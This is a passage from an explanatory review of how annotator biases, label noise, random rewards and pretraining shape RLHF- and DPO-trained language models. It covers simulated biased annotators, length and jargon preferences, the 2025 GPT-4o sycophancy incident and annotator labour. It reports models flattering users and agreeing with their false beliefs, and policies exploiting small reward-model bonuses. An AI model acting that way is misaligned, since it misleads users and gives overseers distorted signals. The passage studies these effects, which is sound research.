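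| Explanation | Extra score for Emily (a) | Annotators' biases (θₖ) | Predicted votes for Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is bias | 0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 62%, 73%, 82% |
| The preference reflects quality | 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 62%, 73%, 82% |

With β = 0.1, training leaves the reference policy's odds of signing as Emily unchanged under the first explanation and multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, under the second.

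Adding any constant to the feature's score and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves all the predicted votes the same. The votes still determine the differences between annotators' biases, as long as the annotators are linked, directly or through other annotators, by having judged some of the same pairs in which only one response had the feature.

More votes from the same people would not help, so the team needs another source of information. It could choose a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, or collect some judgments from people it knows to be unbiased. Standard DPO in effect sets every θₖ to zero and treats the whole shared preference as quality. This is clearly wrong for a name in a signature, but it may be partly right for length, since a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information.

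### Simulated annotators with known biases

Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public dataset with identified annotators and gender- or race-coded responses, so they built Signed-UltraFeedback. They took 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback and signed most of them with first names associated with white or Black women or men. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two responses were identical except for the name.

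Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, then voted according to the formula above. All three classes leaned towards woman-coded names by a similar amount. Two leaned towards Black-coded names, and the third leaned slightly the other way. The researchers stress that these leanings are constructed and do not measure human prejudice.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B with standard DPO and with their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), which estimates the annotators' biases while it trains the policy. They also tested Group-DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model fits worst. The table shows the percent probability that each policy assigned to woman-coded and Black-coded names when signing an answer.

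| Policy | Woman-coded, Qwen | Black-coded, Qwen | Woman-coded, Llama | Black-coded, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.8 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Standard DPO | 96.4 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| Group-DRO | 92.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| BA-DPO, one shared number per feature | 54.9 | 60.8 | 49.2 | 55.5 |
| BA-DPO, shared number plus 60 deviations | 54.2 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 55.2 |

Standard DPO turned a nearly even split into near certainty, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. Adding 60 personal deviations barely changed the policy, as the theory predicts, but it did help predict individual votes. For Qwen, accuracy on pairs that differed in race-coding rose from 65% to 75%. Group-DRO removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because it is designed for disagreement between groups, and a leaning that every group shares produces no such disagreement.

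The race-coded names are a good test of how far opposing leanings cancel. When the responses were otherwise identical, the three classes picked the Black-coded name about 91%, 41% and 71% of the time. Overall, it received 67% of these votes, compared with the 76% expected if everyone had held the average leaning of 1.13 in log-odds. Disagreement reduced the visible preference to 0.70.

Yet the Qwen policy trained on these votes gave Black-coded names a probability of 99%. The researchers used β = 0.1, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by e^(0.70/0.1), or about 1,100. Partial cancellation does little to prevent a biased policy when training magnifies the remaining preference.

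The simulation favours BA-DPO in one respect, because the researchers generated the votes with the formula that the method assumes. The results also depend on how fast different parts of the model learn. BA-DPO starts with all the biases at zero and adjusts them at a much higher learning rate than the policy, so the shared preference mostly ends up in θ̄. When the researchers made the policy learn four times as fast, in a check with one training run per setting, the share of the shift removed fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for Black-coded ones, although the estimated gender bias hardly changed. This fits the theorem, since the division of the preference between θ̄ and the policy depends on the details of training when the votes don't determine it.

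The probabilities also differ from what a user would see. When the Qwen reference policy wrote signatures, 79% had Black-coded names, because many of those names begin with the same few word fragments and the sampling method favoured those fragments. After DPO, nearly all signatures had Black-coded names, and three names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya) accounted for 87% of signatures. The race-coded shift was therefore smaller in the written text than in the probabilities, but the names became much less varied.

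### Real annotators and longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues repeated the comparison on MultiPref, using 30,847 votes from 227 real annotators. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Long responses won 73% of the votes on such pairs, or about 2.7 to 1.

DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) for Qwen and from 310 to 378 for Llama. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in both. For a third model, Mistral-7B, DPO added 82 tokens and BA-DPO again removed about half.

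It is unclear whether removing half is enough, because nobody knows how much of the extra length is useful. The researchers also checked whether each policy's implicit scores predicted annotators' choices better when the responses differed in length. For standard DPO, accuracy on those pairs was 12.6 percentage points higher with Qwen and 9.5 points higher with Llama. By this measure, BA-DPO removed most of the reliance on length, reducing the difference to 2 points or less with Qwen and to between 3 and 5 points with Llama.

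The annotators favoured responses with Markdown, such as headings and bullet points, as strongly as they favoured long ones, by about 2.7 to 1 in each case. DPO shifted the implicit scores towards formatting, but it raised the share of formatted answers only from 58.3% to 61.8% for Qwen and from 56.0% to 56.7% for Llama, which is within the variation between training runs. Two equally strong preferences in the same votes can therefore have very different effects on what a model writes.

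### Why the starting model affects the size of the shift

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula that may explain some of this difference. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let q be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user. At the optimum, training changes this share by:

change = q(1 − q)(M₁ − M₀)/Z

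M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree, M₀ is the same average over responses that don't, and Z is the average over all responses.

Suppose agreeing responses score 0.2 higher than the others and β = 0.1. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 65% of the time. If the reference policy agrees 0.1% of the time, the trained policy agrees less than 1% of the time. The labels are equally biased in both cases, but training has little to reinforce if the model rarely produces the behaviour, as with the keyword rewards.

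The same formula applies to any feature, including formatting. A model that formats 58% of its answers may almost always format some kinds of answer and almost never format others. If so, q(1 − q) is close to zero for most prompts, and training can change the outputs only slightly. Ferrara and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A developer who compares only average scores can also wrongly predict whether training will make a model agree with users more often. Suppose a tenth of agreeing responses score 1 and the rest score 0, while every response that corrects the user scores 0.2. Corrections have the higher average, and training with β = 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 19%. With β = 0.1, training raises it to 99%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses that score 1.

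### Features that reward models overrate

If reward models only copied what annotators share, their preferences should match people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and keep the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three commercial chatbots used as judges.

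Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. For jargon and vagueness, reward models chose differently from the majority on more than half of the pairs.

The results for the other features were different. Reward models usually preferred lists, but so did people, and the models' preferences conflicted with people's on only about 13% of pairs. Reward models also chose flattering or agreeable responses slightly less often than people did. The chatbots used as judges chose these responses 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. So human annotators may be a source of sycophancy, but switching to AI annotators could make it worse.

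The preference for jargon may have begun as a small imbalance in the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. For list-like structure, the figure was 65.5%.

A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. On ordinary pairs, differences in quality would usually outweigh that gap. In the rewritten pairs little else differs, so even a small bonus for jargon can decide which response scores higher. The reward models may therefore give jargon only a small but consistent bonus, despite the high rate of conflict. A policy can still exploit that bonus when the penalty is weak.

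Developers who try to remove a shared leaning can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models incorrect answers to school mathematics problems and both concise and wordy versions of the correct answers. An older model chose the correct answer over the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse on the wordy versions and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

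Other biases remained. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The developers had corrected for length because they knew about that bias. The theorem on votes suggests why they had to correct for it, since votes alone don't show that a shared preference is a mistake.

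### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

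This fits the view that training picks up what raters have in common. Users differ in what they ask and how carefully they rate, but these differences would not cancel a widespread preference for agreement. Some evidence suggests that annotators share this preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

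But the incident doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings, because that would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and each of the changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The failure of the company's checks is easier to interpret. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. If users like being agreed with, a test of which model they prefer will favour the sycophantic one.

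### Leanings that predate human feedback

Reward models usually start as language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of that earlier training remains. The researchers compared ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They calculated each model's score for every possible one-token answer to 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

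Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists group under "agency", relatively high. Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, or "communion". In an earlier study, one developer trained two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, on the same preference data. The Llama-based model's top answers were versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model's were versions of "Love".

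The difference was a matter of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those from Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, including in versions without instruction training. They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they varied the amount of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

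That threshold may not apply to other models. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

Since both models learned from identical labels, the annotators can't explain the difference between them. The experiments do not show whether either model's values are further from most people's, and one-word answers may not be a good guide to how a chatbot would handle a real conversation. But the results suggest that a team could distinguish the two sources of bias by adding labels, because a leaning inherited from the starting model should usually weaken as labels are added, while one that annotators share should not.

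Reward models may also share inherited tendencies. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the opinions implied by seven reward models with survey answers from 60 US demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups by agreement was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On average, the models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education.

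Elle did not compare the reward models with their base models, so the pattern could come from similar text or from similar preference data. It might even come from the measure, because a reward model that gives all the answers to a question nearly equal scores will look closest to the group with the most evenly divided opinions.

Sycophancy seems to have a different origin. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that another option was right. They counted how often the model switched to the suggested answer, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

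| Model family | Switches by the base model | Switches by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cue. Qwen was the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier assistant models to select and generate some of its initial training text. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

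These results make it unlikely that most sycophancy of this kind comes directly from internet text, but they do not prove that preference labels cause it. The training between the two versions normally includes imitation of sample answers before preference training, and models may learn from the samples to go along with users.

Human preference data tends to favour familiar text, according to work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). That paper reports that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging.

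Neither annotators' shared preferences nor the starting model explains every bias. There is strong evidence that annotators' preferences make answers longer, and that a model's initial training affects which values its scores favour. For sycophancy, both annotators and sample answers are plausible sources. Even when feedback carries no information, the starting model can influence the result if random rewards strengthen tendencies it already has.

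### How far the views conflict

The fourth view is compatible with much of the averaging view. Both allow that personal deviations largely cancel, leaving the average. They conflict only if one assumes that the average must be correct.

This view overlaps more with the patterned-noise explanation. The annotators who accepted long technical answers they couldn't follow were inconsistent, but they all erred in the same direction, so their mistakes were also a shared leaning.

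The labels may not be enough to identify the cause. For example, two pools of annotators could both choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time. In the first pool, each annotator chooses the longer one with a probability of 60%. In the second, 60% of annotators always choose it and 40% never do.

| | Everyone wavers | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the longer response | 60% | 60% |
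| Two annotators agree | 52% | 52% |
| One annotator repeats the same choice | 52% | 100% |
| Score gap the reward model learns | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If each annotator votes only once, the datasets from the two pools look the same, and so do the models trained on them. Telling the pools apart would require repeated judgments from each annotator.

The views differ more over what a team should do. Someone who blames inconsistency might remove the annotators who disagree most with the rest. In Signed-UltraFeedback, that would drop the class that leaned slightly away from Black-coded names. The remaining annotators would agree more often, but the average leaning would rise from 1.13 to about 1.87, and the policy would learn a stronger bias.

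*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that annotators often work under the same conditions, so whatever affects one person's judgment may affect everyone's at once. If a long shift leaves them all tired, for example, they may contradict themselves more often and still drift towards the same kind of answer. Comparing their labels with each other would not expose the drift, because all the labels would come from tired annotators.

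## Whether random feedback alone can push the weights in one direction

A training algorithm can sometimes turn purely random feedback into a consistent push on the weights, even though the feedback contains no pattern for the model to learn. Research on noisy labels in simple networks and on random rewards in reinforcement learning has shown this effect. The averaging argument, by which random feedback moves the weights without favouring any direction, therefore doesn't always hold.

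### How noise can favour some weights over others

Suppose a model multiplies its two weights, u and v, and should output 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). Suppose also that a coin flip at each training step sets the target to 0 or 2. The average target is still 1, so the noise doesn't push the output up or down on average.

Let g be the output minus the noisy target, and η the step size. With a loss of g²/2, each step changes the weights as follows:

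new u = u − ηgv

new v = v − ηgu

Squaring both and subtracting gives:

new u² − new v² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

The change in u² − v² depends on g only through g², so errors in opposite directions both shrink the difference instead of cancelling. With a step size of 0.01, a target of 2 moves the weights from (4, 0.25) to (4.0025, 0.29), and a target of 0 moves them to (3.9975, 0.21). In both cases the difference falls from 15.9375 to 15.9359. Training keeps the product uv near 1, so over many thousands of steps the weights drift towards (1, 1). Without noise, g would be zero at (4, 0.25) and the weights would stay there.

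Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version of this. If training starts near a perfect fit and adds fresh noise to the labels at every step, it comes close to a point where the following quantity has zero slope:

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B

L is the loss without noise, σ is the size of the noise, B is the number of examples per step, and R is a penalty on sharpness, so R is high where small changes to the weights change the outputs a lot. For small step sizes, R is about a quarter of the loss's total curvature. In the example, that is (u² + v²)/4, or about 4 at (4, 0.25) and 0.5 at (1, 1). Adding 0.1 to v changes the output by 0.4 at the first point and by 0.1 at the second.

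The more recent *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in a larger model. It shows that noise makes the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights. The first layer then lines up with the true solution. Doubling the noise cuts the estimated time needed to start the first stage to a quarter, because the effect again depends on the square of the noise.

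Their proof covers only linear networks that predict numbers, and it leaves out the noise in the second stage. But they also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, giving each label a 5% to 20% chance of being replaced with a random wrong one at every step. Test accuracy improved by about 1.5%, and removing some of the models' weights reduced their accuracy less.

### When the push reaches the outputs

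In the example, (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) give the same output, so the noise changes the weights but nothing a user could see. In other models, weights that fit the training data equally well can give different answers on new data.

In *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022) studied a model that multiplies each input feature by the square of a weight and adds up the results. They proved that, under certain conditions, fresh label noise leads a continuous-time version of training to a sparse solution similar to that of the Lasso, a statistical method that sets many coefficients to zero.

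This result applies to a model trained on a single example with two features, whose values are 1 and 2, and a target of 1. The model could fit the example with a coefficient of 1 on the first feature, a coefficient of 0.5 on the second, or a mixture of the two. Training with label noise leads to the first solution. On a new input where the features are 2 and 1, that model predicts 2, while a model that used only the second feature would predict 0.5.

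This would count as a systematic bias, since the noise selects the same feature every time. Something similar could conceivably happen if the preferred responses in a dataset were always both longer and better formatted. The labels couldn't show which feature mattered, and noise might lead the model to rely on only one. Which one would depend on how the model represents the two features numerically. In the theory, noise pushes the model towards flatter or sparser solutions, not towards long answers or one group of people as such.

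### Why a fixed human label is different

These results need new noise at every step, but an annotator usually labels an example once, and the model sees that same label on every pass through the data. If a mistaken label sets the target in the u × v example to 1.2, the model can learn to output 1.2. The error g is then zero and the drift stops. Choosing training examples at random doesn't restart it, because every example the model fits perfectly gives a gradient of zero. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary training therefore stays at a poor solution that fits all the labels.

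The model can still memorise individual mistakes. If it fits a wrong label by using peculiarities of that item, such as an unusual phrase, it may misjudge other items that share them. When the wrong labels are random, these misjudgments have no common direction, but they still lower accuracy, as in the digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues.

Preference training often comes closer to the theory because it makes only one pass through the data, so each step uses new labels. But one pass may be too short for the drift to matter. In the example above, halving the difference between u² and v² takes several thousand steps, even with noise as large as the target.

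Disagreement can also keep adding noise to training if the dataset records several votes on the same pair. Even after the reward model has matched the two-to-one split on the necklace pair, each vote for the long response still pushes the score gap up by one-third, and the vote for the short one pushes it down by two-thirds. These pushes cancel on average, but they continue throughout training. Recording only the majority label would remove them.

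### Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning supplies fresh noise more readily, because the policy keeps generating new answers and each one gets a new reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards of 1 or 0 chosen by coin flip. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers earned a reward. Accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount even when each answer had only a 0.1% chance of a reward.

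These rewards should have had no effect on average, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn an above-average reward. This is the J = 0 case in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, which predicts no progress.

Llama and OLMo2 models behaved more as expected, gaining little from random rewards or getting worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

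The researchers also made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training. The table shows the effect on MATH-500 accuracy.

| Model | Normal prompt | Answer begins with the Python sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 18.6% |

So strengthening the same habit would help one model and harm another. The habit probably doesn't account for all of Qwen's improvement, though. If Qwen's accuracy with code and its accuracy without code had each stayed the same, using code in 95.6% of answers would have raised its overall accuracy to only about 59%, about half the observed gain. Shao and colleagues mention giving less repetitive answers as another habit that training can strengthen.

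### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthened the habit, since random rewards don't explain the change. Clipping limits how much the algorithm can change a token's probability in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.80 to 0.96, but only from 0.01 to 0.012.

Clipping also stops random pushes from cancelling. Once a token passes its upper limit, answers with above-average rewards no longer push it up, but answers with below-average rewards can still push it down. A rare token reaches this limit easily. A token with a probability of 0.85 never does, because its limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1. But if that token falls below its lower limit of 0.68, clipping blocks further downward pushes and still allows upward ones. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common, whatever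 the rewards are.

When the researchers disabled clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens stopped rising and accuracy no longer improved reliably, though it still improved a lot with some random seeds. Two of their three ways of disabling clipping also changed the batch sizes and cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the model had less opportunity to change in those runs. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the original paper but presented clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

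Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and reached a different conclusion. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with it got worse. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because the ordinary signal keeps changing direction under random rewards. Its total effect grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a small push in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. A constant push one-seventeenth as large could therefore have an equal effect after about 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The improvement in runs without clipping is stronger evidence,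 because it shows that clipping isn't necessary for a gain.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping mainly makes the policy less varied. Their theory also predicts a small effect without clipping, which depends on the square of the step size, like the drift in the u × v example. For a policy with two options, random rewards on average make the more likely option even more likely if its probability starts below about 82%, and less likely if it starts above that.

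### Contamination, model strength and the starting checkpoint

Random rewards may also help the model recall test problems it saw during earlier training. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) cites a result that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch such models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

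The results from Shao and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on a 2024 mathematics competition. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were newer than the model's training data, random and other faulty rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu separately argue that, to support claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the gains should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

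Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to model strength. In a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, but training later became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been trained on the test problems, didn't improve in the same way. Contamination therefore isn't enough to produce a gain, but the Llama result doesn't rule it out as a cause, because the model's base and teacher also showed signs of contamination.

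The argument from model strength compares random rewards with correct ones. If n of G answers to a question are right, random rewards lose this much of the signal in favour of the right answers:

average loss = n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. In both cases, the loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, which is n(G − n)/G when n of G answers are right, so the average signal under random rewards is zero. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

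Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training. They generated new arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorised them. A checkpoint that started at 13.5% accuracy gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Neither memorised test problems nor high initial accuracy can explain that result.

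The runs varied widely around that average, however. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four ended, on average, close to where they started. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Random rewards sometimes produce a large improvement, but they don't reliably improve answers even within one family of models.

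In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints, one from the end of the first stage of training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. Each combination in the table had 16 runs.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
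| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. The prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run with a third checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction may trigger useful habits that random rewards can then strengthen by chance.

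None of these explanations covers every result. Clipping can push the weights in a consistent direction, but models also improve without it. The findings are more consistent about the importance of the starting model, which matters because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

### What this means for human feedback

If the same process occurred in RLHF, meaningless feedback could strengthen a chatbot's existing habits. A model that already opened most of its answers with praise might do so more often, and a developer might wrongly conclude that annotators liked praise. This is only a possibility, since these experiments measured performance on problems with definite answers.

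RLHF also differs from those experiments in ways that should weaken the effect. Shao and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, while RLHF normally includes one. If every response has the same average reward, the best policy under that penalty is the reference policy, so the penalty should work against any drift. DPO with coin-flip labels should also resist drift, because its loss is lowest, on average, when the policy's preference between two responses matches the reference policy's. DPO also has no clipping rule.

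Random labels could still give a separate reward model accidental preferences that the policy then exploits. But another set of random labels would probably produce different preferences, so even a strong tendency in a single chatbot would be noise rather than systematic bias.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run the equivalent experiment on human preference data. Gupta and Joshi largely exclude reward models trained on human preferences from their survey. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends faulty rewards as a routine control for reinforcement learning, which researchers could adapt to RLHF.

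Researchers could test this by replacing every label in an ordinary preference dataset with a coin flip, and repeating the process to make ten independent sets of labels. They would then train a reward model and a policy on each set, and compare the policies with the starting model on length, formatting, agreement with users' false beliefs and treatment of different groups. If the training algorithm had no bias toward longer or shorter answers, all ten policies would change length in the same direction only about once in 500 experiments.

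A consistent shift would show that annotators' preferences aren't needed to produce a bias. Repeating the experiment with another starting model would show whether the direction depends on the model's existing tendencies, and repeating it without clipping would test Shao and colleagues' explanation. The researchers could also compare fixed coin flips with new ones drawn at every step, to see whether memorisation prevents the drift that label-noise theory predicts.

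## What happens to a model when its annotators change

Annotators leave, others replace them and instructions change, sometimes within weeks, though most of the arguments so far treat the annotator pool as fixed. These changes affect the model only if the newcomers judge differently from their predecessors, and they can then do so in three ways. A few people may supply most of the labels, so that their habits dominate. Each group of annotators may handle a different subject, so that the model associates the group's habits with that subject. Or standards may shift between batches of labels, so that a model trained on all the batches matches none of their standards.

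Models learn the habits of particular annotators, at least when trained on small datasets. It is less clear how much this matters for a chatbot, because most of the experiments used other tasks or simulated annotators.

### How labelling work is organised

AI companies buy much of their human feedback from contractors, who hire people project by project. Mercor, a contractor that has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). One of them, whom the article calls Katya, joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her whose model the work was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She was next offered work rating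 conversations between a chatbot and its users, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later.

Much larger projects can end just as abruptly. Mercor's Musen project for Meta had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Ngo (2025) reports in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Mercor ended it in November 2025, citing "project scope changes", and then offered the workers a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. A new project therefore doesn't always mean new labellers. But sometimes a whole contractor closes. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the labelling company Sama is winding down.

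People who stay in this work often move between tasks. One trainer in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts, reviewing videos and fixing unnatural phrasing before her contract ended. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union is campaigning for better conditions, and its respondents may not represent the whole workforce. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with other full-time jobs and recent graduates among these workers, so many of them may see the work as temporary.

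These accounts show that projects are short, but they don't show how much annotator turnover there was for any particular model. AI companies generally don't publish how many people labelled a dataset, how long each person stayed, who worked on which subjects or when the instructions changed. Workers often can't supply these details because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Kenyan association of data labellers that wants to end the harshest of these agreements.

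### When a few people supply most of the labels

A pool of 100 annotators sounds large enough for personal leanings to cancel. But suppose that 5 of them supply 80% of the labels, or 16% each, and the other 95 share the remaining 20%. The pool's leaning is roughly an average of the individual leanings, weighted by each person's share of the labels, wₖ. If individual leanings vary independently with a standard deviation of s, the pool's leaning has this standard deviation:

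s × √(Σₖ wₖ²)

For n annotators who do equal amounts of work, the formula gives s/√n. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of annotators:

effective number = 1/Σₖ wₖ²

The five busiest people contribute 5 × 0.16² = 0.128 to the sum, and the other 95 together add about 0.0004. The effective number of annotators is therefore about 7.8, so this pool averages out personal leanings only as well as about 8 annotators with equal workloads would.

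The difference can be large after training. Suppose s is 0.5, so that an annotator one standard deviation above a neutral average picks the longer of two otherwise equal responses 62% of the time. A pool of 100 equal annotators would typically deviate from the average leaning by 0.05, and the uneven pool by 0.18. With β = 0.1, the first deviation changes the optimal policy's odds by a factor of about 1.6, and the second by a factor of about 6. This is noise rather than systematic bias, because a new pool might lean the other way.

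Some real datasets are nearly this uneven. About 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early preference data, so its effective number of annotators was at most about 31, however many others took part.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how well a model handles examples from writers whose work it wasn't trained on. They used three datasets of language questions for which they knew who had written each example. For each dataset, they chose five groups of five less productive writers, removed one group's examples from the training data, and trained BERT on the rest. They compared its accuracy on that group's examples with its accuracy on a random set of the same size. The effective numbers in the table are derived from the five largest shares of the writing.

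| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the five busiest | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Effective number of writers, at most | 13 | 10 | 75 |
| Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

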